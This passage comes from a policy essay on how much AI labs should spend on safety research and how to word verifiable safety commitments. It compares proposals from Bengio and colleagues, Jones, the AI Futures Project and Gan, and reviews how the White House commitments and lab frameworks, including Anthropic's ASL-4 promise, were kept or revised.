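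Competition does not rule out spending somewhat more on safety research either. Suppose that a lab's progress on capabilities is proportional to what it spends on them, and that it moves 5% of that money to safety research. After a year, it would be about 18 days behind where it would otherwise have been. Anthropic's six-week delay was more than twice as long. The lab's delay could be shorter, because the last dollar spent on research usually achieves less than the first, or longer if better models speed up the research that follows. On the same assumption, moving 20% would put the lab about ten weeks behind after a year, which is enough to use up most of a three-month lead.

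Some spending on alignment may pay for itself. Zvi Mowshowitz believes that all the labs are "massively underinvesting" in alignment and safety, and that spending more would serve their own interests because customers would use and buy more of their AI. He offers no figures, and his argument is more plausible for research that makes current models follow instructions and stay within their permissions than for research with no near-term product.

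### Promises that depend on what others do

A lab that will not act alone can still promise to act if others do. Anthropic has made three such promises in an appendix to its policy. Two of them are about "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety and delay until it can. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't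 necessarily delay anything.

These promises make the competition argument testable, because a lab that says "we would, but our rivals won't" has to state what it would do if its rivals did. The promises also give rivals a reason to show their safety work, since a rival that can prove it is being careful may lead Anthropic to take similar care.

Their weakness is that someone has to judge whether the conditions hold. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know and will have to use its judgement. When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on the default, which Williams and Freund point out was reversed in version 3.0. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not match them. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same, or if it has a clear lead.

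If labs make commitments that apply only when every competitor takes part, one careless company can release all the others by staying out. A lab that is a few months behind may prefer a race, which gives it a chance to catch up, to an agreement that keeps everyone in their present order. And if each lab promises to act only after the others have acted, none of them ever has to act. A lab could avoid these problems by naming a smaller group of rivals and a date on which they would all start.

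Rivals that agree to slow down together may also break competition law, which generally restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, by the lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), treats this as a risk that labs can reduce. Competition law is much less of an obstacle to one lab publicly copying another's safeguard, because that requires no agreement.

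### The race to the top

Amodei hopes that labs will copy one another's good practices without any agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he describes the aim of this race to the top as making safety "something on which AI companies compete". He has since stressed that he does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He counts on the influence of recruits, on other companies adopting published safety techniques, and on detailed public risk analyses that help society oversee the whole industry.

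There is some evidence that policies and promises spread from one lab to others. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its original RSP, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have now done so. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on such frameworks. OpenAI also followed Anthropic in promising to admit embedded evaluators. These examples don't show that the companies' models became safer, and evaluators have received only partial access, which suggests that a practice can weaken as labs put it into effect.

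Bad examples can spread in the same way. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will cite version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding the Roadmaps and Risk Reports that Anthropic adopted in exchange.

Mowshowitz raises a more fundamental objection, that Anthropic's example also speeds up the race for capability. He points to Amodei's concession that a company can still influence others from second place, though less powerfully. If so, Anthropic doesn't need to lead in capability to drive a race to the top, and it could give up some of its lead and keep much of its influence. He also suspects that the evidence from recruits is slightly inflated, because people who want to join Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever responsible practice it is known for.

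Neither man can show how fast rivals would have moved without Anthropic, so the net effect on risk remains unknown. The objection is still useful for judging labs. A lab deserves more credit for a safety practice that others can copy, such as a published test or a new kind of report, than for being ahead, which its investors want anyway.

### Whether labs should be the main home of this research

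All of these requests assume that labs should do much of the alignment research themselves, and some critics think they shouldn't. A lab that finds a serious fault in its own model has a reason to delay a product it needs to sell. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether an industry racing for customers and investors should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while it called for a slowdown. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, accepts that many people in the labs are sincere in their views about safety. But in an interview with Tom's Hardware, he warns against letting companies form a "safety cartel" that decides which risks are acceptable and who may compete.

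The public shares the benefits of alignment research, so it makes sense for taxpayers to help fund independent institutes that do it. An institute with no model to sell can publish an unwelcome result without losing customers, and can spend years on a problem that has no commercial use. It can also keep a group of researchers together when a company loses interest. If the 25 or so researchers remaining on OpenAI's Superalignment team had worked for an outside body with its own budget, OpenAI could have stopped cooperating with them but could not have dissolved the team.

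The usual objection to relying on outside researchers is that they lack the models and the compute, and grants alone do not solve that. OpenAI's $10 million in grants would have covered less than a tenth of the cost of one frontier model. Public funding has its own problem, because a government that wants to win the AI race may be reluctant to fund research whose findings would slow it down.

Outsiders lack access largely because labs do not give it to them. Labs have legitimate reasons for caution, including trade secrets and the risk of model weights being stolen, but they could address many of these concerns by letting researchers run approved experiments on the lab's own computers. Labs are also partly responsible for fixing the shortage of capable outside organisations. Anthropic has argued that broad external review of its Risk Reports is not yet feasible because few established bodies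 can do it. Williams and Freund reply that a commitment to work with such bodies would encourage people to create them.

Lab grants can help build these organisations, but some of the conflict of interest remains. Researchers who need a lab to renew their funding may avoid the questions that would annoy it most. A lab can reduce this pressure by paying into a fund that an independent panel distributes, committing the money for several years and giving up any right to approve the results. The same protections should apply to model access, because researchers who fear losing it have much the same reason to stay quiet.

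## How much of a lab's resources safety research should get

Proposals for funding safety research range from 5% of a lab's compute to a third of its research budget, and one economist's estimates reach several percent of national income. A *safety share* is the fraction of a lab's staff, money or compute that goes to safety research. Because these proposals use different totals, a share is meaningful only if the total is specified.

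### The call for a third

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) calls on "major tech companies and public funders" to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on safety and ethical use. The paper appeared in *Science* in May 2024, and its 25 authors include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

The request is for a third of the research and development budget, which excludes the cost of serving customers, so it amounts to a good deal less than a third of a lab's total spending. It also covers much more than alignment, including oversight, interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, reducing bias, and building defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. A lab could therefore meet the request in full while spending far less than a third of that budget on alignment research.

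Bengio and colleagues give good reasons for spending more than labs did in 2023. They cite an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety, and they argue that the open problems are unlikely to resolve themselves as models get stronger. Few people have worked on many of these problems, so more research may make progress, though they admit that nobody knows whether it can solve them in time. These reasons would just as well support a quarter or a half, and the paper contains no calculation that arrives at a third. They describe the amount as comparable to funding for capabilities, which suggests that they wanted rough parity.

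### What a society should be willing to pay

Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates what a whole country, rather than a single lab, should spend. Jones starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies put on a life when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head ($85,000). If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, people could reasonably give up 5–10% of their income every year to remove it.

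That assumes the money works. Jones therefore multiplies three things to find the ratio of safety spending to everything else people consume:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when everyone spends 1% more, and Jones cautiously guesses that it is 0.01. The risk, δ, is 1%. The value of a person's remaining life, v, is about 180 years of average consumption. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 by 180 gives 1.8%, his rough lower bound for the share of GDP.

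Optimal spending is much higher in his full model, mainly because he assumes that spending reduces risk more effectively. He assumes that spending could remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. If spending could remove at most a fifth of the risk, that figure falls to 5.9%.

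As safety spending becomes more effective, the best amount to spend first rises and then falls. If spending a year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk, the best amount in Jones's model is 7.2% of GDP. It rises to 15.8% in the baseline, where the same spending would remove 50%, but falls to 12.5% at 80%, because less money is then needed to remove the risk. If spending is only one-fifth as effective as in the baseline, the best amount is zero. Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

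Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety research removes, so the number that most affects the calculation is an assumption. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he can't say exactly what the right number is. His result still counts against the claim that society can't afford more safety research. Spending at least 1% of GDP is worthwhile in about two thirds of the runs of his model, even though the model places no value on future generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise find that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without any special weight on the distant future, justifies far more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

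None of this converts into a share of a lab's budget. One percent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion a year. Anthropic's compute cost $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to accounts cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). At that rate, 1% of GDP is about thirteen times Anthropic's annual compute bill. Jones's total would also have to cover everything else that reduces the risk, including government work and defences against engineered viruses, and he doesn't divide it among potential funders.

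Jones also counts the benefits to everybody, but a lab receives only a small part of them. That is a reason to share the cost of safety research, and he ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to fund it.

### Floors that would also slow a lab down

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) that the US government could require labs to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. A lab could also meet the safety requirement by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

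That would leave only 5% for capability research, and this limit is the main purpose of the plan. Quoting the 25% alone leaves out the part that slows the lab down. Both figures are examples from a set of tentative ideas that the group put together in less than a week.

The group would first require labs to spend at least about 5% of their compute on safety research, a share small enough to do little harm if a lab secretly spent all of it on capability. The minimum would rise to something like 25% once this compute was producing safety results without too much capability progress. Labs would publish the results, so an auditor wouldn't have to decide which projects count as safety research. A lab that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and then give the results to its rivals.

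Openness may make the research less relevant, since a lab might keep its production code out of any experiment it has to publish. Some capability research would also pass as safety research. In its own modelling, the AI Futures Project assumes that the safety compute would advance capability as much as spending another 5% of the lab's compute directly on capability.

The group doesn't think fixed shares are the best policy. Most of the extra time they provide comes while models are still fairly weak, and the group would rather have it later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help with alignment. It would prefer a legal limit on the risk each lab creates, as estimated by independent assessors, but thinks this would be harder to run well.

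### Where a lab could get the compute

Capability research is only one possible source of extra compute for safety research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M, models a lab that initially uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. He asks whether the compute for more safety research should come from capability research or from serving customers.

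His scenario runs for 18 months, from when AI fully automates coding to when it outperforms top experts at nearly everything. During that time, danger builds up with each month that the lab runs a dangerous model and with each increase in capability, however slowly the lab gets there. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces both kinds of danger.

If a lab takes the compute for safety research from serving customers, every new capability still arrives on schedule, but customers get less service. If it takes the compute from capability research, safety researchers have longer to prepare for each new level of capability, but the lab also spends longer at each dangerous level. Customers also wait longer for better models and for the chips that become available when the capability research is finished.

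The better source of extra safety compute depends on how useful those freed chips are. In Gan's baseline, the lab should take the compute from customers if they could use more than 63.5% of the lab's compute once the 18 months end. Below that threshold, finishing sooner is worth less to customers, so the lab should take some from capability research as well.

The threshold moves a lot when the assumptions change. Gan assumes that customers value additional service less as they get more of it. If that value falls faster than in his baseline, capability research should give up some compute regardless of what happens to the freed chips. If it falls more slowly, all the compute for safety should come from serving customers. The answer also changes if capability research already takes more than 64% of a lab's compute, because a small cut then delays it less. Gan thinks this may describe Anthropic,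 whose paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. But the rest includes free users and other internal work, so he can't be sure.

Gan distinguishes between taking compute from customers and taking it from capability research, and the difference matters for a lab under competition. Taking it from customers reduces revenue but preserves the lab's lead, at least until the lost revenue limits how many chips the lab can buy. Taking it from capability research slows that research, but the slowdown may be proportionally smaller than the cut in compute. Gan assumes that halving the compute for capability research slows it by about 30%, because each added chip contributes less than the one before. In one of his policies, capability research falls from 50% to 40.7% of compute, and the lab finishes only about five weeks late.

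### What the extra compute buys

Gan looks for the policy that most reduces the chance of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose. In his main case, they can lose at most 11.5% of the service they would have received over the 18 months. The table shows the results of raising that limit when all the extra safety compute comes from compute that would have served customers. The larger safety shares follow from his formula.

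| Service customers give up | Constant safety share of all compute | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if the lab varies the share over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 75% | – |
| 11.5% | 14.8% | 58% | 51% |
| 34.5% | 31% | 41% | 36% |
| 69.1% | 46% | 31% | 30% |

The fall from 75% to 51% is Gan's headline result. If the starting chance is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. The better results in the last column come from putting more compute into safety research early. In the main case, the lab starts with more than a third of its compute on safety research and returns to 5% by halfway to the final capability level. What it learns early protects it for the rest of the period, and customers lose less because the models are still relatively weak.

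The AI Futures Project offered the 75% "for the sake of example", not as a forecast. In the same example, the risk was 40% under a strict safety regime. Gan treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, and uses it to work out how productive safety research is. He calls this a modelling choice, and most of the benefit depends on it.

Gan tests the assumption by making safety research a quarter as productive as in the baseline while leaving the underlying danger unchanged. Raising the safety share to 14.5% then lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 97.9% to 96.8%. When research is 1.5 times as productive as in the baseline, the same share lowers the chance from 51% to 31%.

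His baseline also assumes that the danger ends after 18 months, perhaps because AI systems that are still under control can align their successors. If the danger from running the final model continues in full, the extra research makes almost no difference and catastrophe is nearly certain. His model covers a single lab with no profit motive and assumes that a regulator can see exactly how the lab uses its compute.

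Even if all of this were right, the model wouldn't determine how much safety research a lab should do, because Gan chose the 11.5% limit himself and a different limit gives a different safety share. A regulator can use his method to work out how to make good use of a sacrifice once somebody has decided how large it should be.

### Spend until the next unit does more good elsewhere

A general rule in economics implies that a lab should keep moving money to safety research until the last dollar produces as much value there as it would in its best other use. The invented figures below show how this works for a lab that moves its research budget in blocks of five percentage points. All values are in the same arbitrary units.

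| Block of the budget | Value to the public as safety research | Value to the lab as safety research | Value in its best other use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 5% | 40 | 16 | 8 |
| 5–10% | 24 | 10 | 9 |
| 10–15% | 15 | 6 | 10 |
| 15–20% | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| 20–25% | 8 | 3 | 12 |

Each additional block of resources adds less value to safety research than the last, because the lab funds the best projects first. Each block also takes more value from the other use, because the lab has to cancel better projects to free it up. A lab that counts only its own benefit stops at 10%. If it counted the benefit to everyone, it would continue to 20%, where the next block would be worth the same in either use. Outsiders have good reason to ask for the additional 10 percentage points.

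Applying the rule to averages can lead a lab to put too much into safety research. At 25%, the last block would have done more good elsewhere, even though the five blocks of safety research are together worth 98 to the public and the five blocks of other work only 50. Ignoring the harm that the other use may do can lead the lab to put in too little. If capability research creates enough risk to cancel half its value to the public, the last block is worth 8 as safety research and only 6 otherwise, so the lab should move that block to safety research as well.

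No lab has a table like this with real numbers. Researchers can roughly compare two safety projects, but they have no common unit for comparing an interpretability result with a better coding model. The rule is more useful for deciding what to ask a lab. A lab that refuses to increase its safety budget should be able to name the best safety project it isn't funding and say what it is spending the money on instead.

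Who picks the projects also matters. In *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research suggests that it makes sense to speak of a lab's "safety budget" when the people choosing the projects want to reduce risk as efficiently as possible. This could describe a careful lab in a hurry, or safety-minded employees who can bargain for the changes they think matter most.

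Asking a lab to spend a percentage of its resources on safety works badly when the lab is trying to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The lab then has a reason to choose whatever pleases them at the lowest cost, even if something else would reduce the risk more. A large share imposed by outsiders may therefore reduce risk less than a smaller one managed by people who care about the result. Outside pressure can still help, since a lab may stop at 10% without it, but outsiders need to ask for more than a percentage.

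### What limits useful spending

It is sometimes fair for a lab not to spend more on safety research, because it couldn't use the money well. Suppose a lab has 50 alignment researchers, and each can design and interpret ten large experiments a year. They can use enough compute for 500 experiments, but compute for another 500 would mostly sit idle or go to making experiments larger than they need to be.

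This becomes a serious problem when compute grows quickly. In Gan's scenario compute doubles every six months, so a safety team with a constant share has four times as many chips after a year. Few teams could quadruple their number of good researchers that quickly. A lab that promises a share of compute therefore also needs a hiring plan, or its safety team will have more compute than it can use.

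Good ideas are also scarce. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can often advance capability by training a bigger model with more compute, but can't solve the main safety problems that way, and some of those problems may need a breakthrough. Gan's model includes a version of this limit. He assumes that half of what a lab learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, for instance because it comes from studying models already in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling the share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

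A shortage of proven ideas is a weaker excuse for spending little on safety research than a shortage of people. When nobody knows which approach will work, a lab can learn a lot from funding several, even if each will probably fail.

Of the limits on safety research, lack of access to the newest models is the one labs can most easily remove. A safety team that gets a new model only weeks before release will have to do much of its work on older ones, and more money won't change that. Because the lab decides who gets access, it can't fairly cite late access as a reason to spend less on safety. A shortage of in-house staff doesn't justify leaving safety compute unused either, since the lab can lend the compute to outside researchers or pay to train new researchers.

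Automated AI research could loosen some of these limits. If AI agents write the code and run the experiments, the 50 researchers might manage 40 experiments each, and they could then use enough compute for 2,000. People would still have to choose the questions and decide whether to believe the answers, and so far automated alignment researchers have a mixed record on work whose results are hard to score. Still, automation probably makes compute a better measure of safety effort than it used to be, because more of the work consists of running models.

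Automation makes capability research more productive too, so it doesn't necessarily justify a larger safety share. In Gan's scenario, capability research becomes ten times as fast for the same compute. Under the marginal rule, the safety share should grow only if automation raises the value of the next unit of safety research more than it raises the value of the alternative. That could happen if faster progress increases the danger, even if safety research speeds up less than capability research.

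### A fixed share, a floor or a rising schedule

The proposals are easier to compare as shares of research compute, which here means compute used for either capability or safety research. The table applies the call for one-third to compute alone, although that call also covers staff and other costs.

| Proposal | As stated | Share of research compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | At least a third of the AI R&D budget | 33% | Expert judgement |
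| AI Futures Project | 25% of all compute, with 70% for customers | 83% | An example, as part of a plan to slow development |
| Gan, constant share | 14.8% of all compute | 23% | Calculated from a chosen limit on lost service |
| Gan, early spending | More than a third of all compute, falling to 5% | Over 40%, falling to 9% | The same |
| Jones | 1.8% of GDP at least, 8.1% on average | None | Calculated from assumed effectiveness |

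The AI Futures Project's 25% is a larger demand than the proposed third, because it would take more than four fifths of a lab's research compute. Jones and Gan derive their numbers, but from inputs that nobody has measured. The other two figures are reasonable negotiating positions, since a discussion has to start from some figure. A lab can't reject them just for being unproven, because nobody has proved that its present share is right either.

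A fixed share is the hardest to defend because the right amount changes with the danger, the supply of researchers and the quality of their ideas. Any number that suits a lab today will probably be wrong in two years. A minimum requires much less agreement. People who think the right share is 15% and people who think it is 50% can both support a minimum of 10%, and a lab can still exceed it. A lab might treat the minimum as its target, which is a good reason to raise the minimum over time.

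Gan and the AI Futures Project seem to disagree about timing, since Gan wants safety's share of compute to be highest at the start and the AI Futures Project wants it to start low. Gan assumes that a regulator can already tell safety research from capability research, while the AI Futures Project proposes a low start because nobody has tested whether regulators can do this. But Gan's schedule begins only when AI fully automates coding. A lab could satisfy both by raising its safety share before then, so that the people and checks are ready when the share needs to be highest.

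Gan's case for reducing the share afterwards is less secure. It depends on the danger fading by the end of the period, and on safety research not becoming much more productive as models improve. If its productivity more than triples, it could be better to save some of the compute for later. A lab should therefore have to justify any reduction at the time rather than plan it in advance.

It is better to tie the increases to capability milestones than to dates, because progress may be faster or slower than anyone expects. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has proposed something similar for automated AI research. Under its proposal, if that research crosses a threshold of severe risk, labs would have an incentive to move resources from the dangerous activity to safety research or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

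A defensible request today would be for labs to devote at least 10% of their research compute to safety research, rising to 25% by the time AI fully automates coding. Both numbers are judgements. 10% is above the roughly 6% that Anthropic estimated for itself in one week of 2026, and 25% is close to Gan's constant share. If the added compute comes entirely from capability research and progress falls in proportion, a lab starting at 6% would lose about two weeks of progress a year at 10% and ten or eleven weeks at 25%.

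A lab could probably bear the smaller loss alone. The larger one would use up most of a three-month lead, so the lab would have to take some of the compute from its customers or wait for its rivals to accept the same floor. If a lab reaches a milestone and believes its researchers can't use the next increase, it should publish its reasons and offer the unused compute to outside researchers.

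## How to word a commitment so that it can be checked

A request such as "at least 10% of research compute" can bind a lab only after it becomes a written promise. Labs have made many written promises since 2023, but researchers who tried to check them often could not tell from the wording what would count as keeping them.

### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024.

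The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. Two of them independently answered every question for every company, and the whole team then settled disagreements. The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months earlier, scored lowest at 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-made content | 92% |
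| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Testing by simulated attack (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives two averages for security because it scores Palantir at 0% in one place and 100% in another. The high score for watermarking is also misleading, since many companies got full marks only because they make no audio or images.

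A score can mean little when a promise names no amount, as the commitment on research shows. Companies promised to "commit generally" to advancing AI safety research, along with privacy, child protection and stronger trust and safety teams. Twelve of the 16 got the point for safety research, which required only that a company produce some research or tools for safeguards and safety tests. Scale AI earned it with one benchmark, the same point Anthropic earned for a whole research programme. On the full commitment, Anthropic and Apple both scored 50%.

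The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 answers, partly because the commitments were ambiguous. Both scorers used the same criteria and had no stake in the outcome, so a company and its critics would probably disagree more often.

Wang and colleagues scored companies using only what the companies had published about themselves, although just one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company could therefore keep a promise privately and score zero for it. It could also get credit for one action while doing something else that worked against the same commitment. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

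### What labs promise in their own frameworks

Labs write their own safety frameworks, so they can choose more exact terms. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the risk-management organisation SaferAI graded twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover four equally weighted subjects: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible.

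In the revised 2026 edition, scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. The scores are low partly because SaferAI applies a demanding standard taken from older industries such as nuclear power and aviation. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. In the revised edition, SaferAI still graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, not version 3.0, which dropped the language implying a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), frameworks that labs had updated by June still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and clear decision authority.

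Some commitments are too vague for a reader to predict what the company would do. Many frameworks call for stronger safeguards when a model gives an attacker "meaningful uplift", without explaining how much help is meaningful. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". If xAI left a model running after discovering that it had helped someone plan an attack, nobody could show that xAI had broken this promise. The word "may" allows either choice, and xAI decides which risks are unjustifiable.

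Other passages are more exact. Naver promised to test its models every three months, or whenever their performance increases sixfold. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. People could still disagree about what counts as a generation, but the threshold specifies a baseline year and a ratio.

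A precisely worded promise can still be inadequate. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company could earn a good score for defining a threshold while setting it too high to catch a dangerous model. Precise wording also doesn't ensure that a company keeps its promise. xAI promised to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that usually describes a model's tests and limits.

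### How Anthropic changed a promise by revising it

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Models at the time were at ASL-2, and ASL-3 was the next level of danger. Higher levels concerned systems that nobody had built, and the policy compared defining them to "building the airplane while flying it". Instead of describing every level at once, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that its definitions would stay one level ahead of its models.

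In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had still not publicly defined ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. That revision, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), treated ASLs as sets of safeguards, and Anthropic now says that ASLs no longer require it to define future levels in advance. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4.

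Whether those thresholds kept the original promise depends on what "define" meant. A threshold identifies when a model needs stronger safeguards, but it doesn't specify them. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that its ASL-4 measures did not exist yet and that "our commitment is to write them before we reach ASL-3". SaferAI found no ASL-4 standard for security or deployment safeguards in the May 2025 policy. Obsolete adds that the policy also lacked the tests Anthropic had promised to warn of an approaching ASL-4 model. Under the original wording, Anthropic had therefore delivered only part of what it promised.

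Anthropic defended the change by saying it had followed a proper process. Its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel with no financial stake in the company. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had also promised from the start to update the policy regularly. It made the change seven months before releasing Opus 4, so this doesn't look like a last-minute attempt to avoid a commitment.

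The weakness was in how Anthropic disclosed the removal of the promise. The main version history did not mention it, so readers had to open a marked-up PDF to find out. Someone who had relied on the 2023 text could easily have gone on believing the promise still applied.

xAI and Google DeepMind also weakened their frameworks in 2025. The table shows some of the changes that Stelling and colleagues found, for which neither company gave a clear reason.

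| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Will notify law enforcement "immediately" | "may notify" |
| Google DeepMind | The safety case "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind | AI research speeds up to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate | It speeds up substantially "from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Names three councils that oversee the framework | "appropriate governance function" |

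Changes like these might reflect lessons learned, or the lab might have simplified the text while making its practice stricter. Unless the lab explains the changes, an outsider can't tell whether it has weakened its commitment. Anthropic did better in 2026, when it published long, detailed reasons for version 3.0.

### The case for rough promises

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that labs should publish rough commitments early and improve them often, as technology companies do with their products. He calls such a commitment a "minimum viable product", a first version good enough to try out and learn from.

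Karnofsky compares AI with older industries. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on a limited set of accidents that damage a reactor's core, and a drug regulator can test for effects chosen in advance. But someone assessing whether AI could help make a biological weapon has to know which steps it could help with, for whom, and how much. Nobody can study this directly until a model with that ability exists, and by then the model may already be dangerous. He thinks mature risk management could take decades to develop. Waiting for it would mean either stopping AI development for that long or letting development continue without safeguards.

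Karnofsky therefore asks critics to worry less about a lack of rigour and look more at how often a company revises its framework, and whether it lists the important open questions and eventually answers them. This is a useful standard, and Anthropic's ASL-4 promise illustrates it. The company listed an open question, what ASL-4 would require, and said when it would answer. By his standard, the part that deserved criticism was removing the deadline without giving an answer.

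His argument is also about things nobody knows yet, but many promises concern things a lab knows well. A lab may not know which test will reveal a deceptive model, but it knows how many chips it has and when its financial year ends. It has good reason to keep a danger threshold provisional, but much less reason to be vague about an amount of compute, a publication date or the name of the person responsible.

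A lab can keep the freedom to learn by stating in advance which parts of a promise it may revise. For those parts, four rules would prevent a revision from emptying the promise:

- The lab publishes the old and new wording side by side, and labels each change as stricter, looser or neutral.
- It explains what it learned that justifies each looser term.
- It gives notice, perhaps 90 days, before a looser term takes effect.
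- It reports whether it kept the old promise up to the day of the change.

The last rule matters most, because without it a lab that is about to miss a target can revise the target and never record a failure. Under these rules, Anthropic could still have dropped the ASL-4 promise in October 2024, but it would have had to label the change as a loosening and defend it at the time, rather than seven months later in reply to a journalist.

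In an emergency, a lab may need to act before the notice period ends. It could tighten a safeguard at once, since nobody needs protection from a stricter safeguard. If it had to loosen one, it could do so for a fixed period, such as 30 days, and publish its reasons the same day.

### Ten questions for a drafter

A draft commitment is ready when an outsider with access to the lab's records could use it to decide whether the lab did what it promised. These questions cover what the outsider would need.

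1. **Who acts?** Name a post, such as the chief executive, so that the duty survives a resignation or a reorganisation. "We" leaves every manager free to assume that it is somebody else's job.
2. **What quantity?** Give a number, or a task that is clearly either done or not done. "Invest heavily" and "prioritise" are neither.
3. **Of what total?** State the total as well as the share, and whether it grows with the company.
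4. **What counts?** List the work that qualifies and the most tempting work that doesn't. Exclusions are often more useful, because disputes start at the edges.
5. **By when?** Set a date for each instalment, not only for the whole.
6. **On what evidence?** Choose records that the lab already keeps for its own purposes, such as computing logs or payroll. They cost less to check and are harder to adjust than a report written for the occasion.
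7. **Checked by whom?** Name the checker, or how the lab will choose one, and what they may see.
8. **With what exceptions?** Describe the events that excuse a shortfall. "Where practicable" excuses all of them.
9. **Changed how?** Separate the terms that the lab may revise from those that are fixed until the end date.
10. **With what consequence?** Decide in advance what the lab owes if it falls short. In its advice to other companies in 2023, Anthropic recommended that missed safety deadlines should directly affect a company's ability to keep training models and to ship products on time.

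Some of the answers can be short, and a small promise may not need an outside checker. But a drafter should only leave an answer out deliberately, because the lab will usually supply the missing answer itself after the fact.

Wording matters even more when a law punishes companies for breaking their own promises. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to write promises that are hard to break. Regulators can counter the second incentive by requiring companies to answer each question rather than letting them choose the terms.

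### The 20% pledge, rewritten

In its 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute, OpenAI partly answered about three of these questions. The version below uses an invented total of 100 million chip-hours a year and one possible reading of the pledge, that OpenAI meant a constant fifth of its July 2023 capacity.

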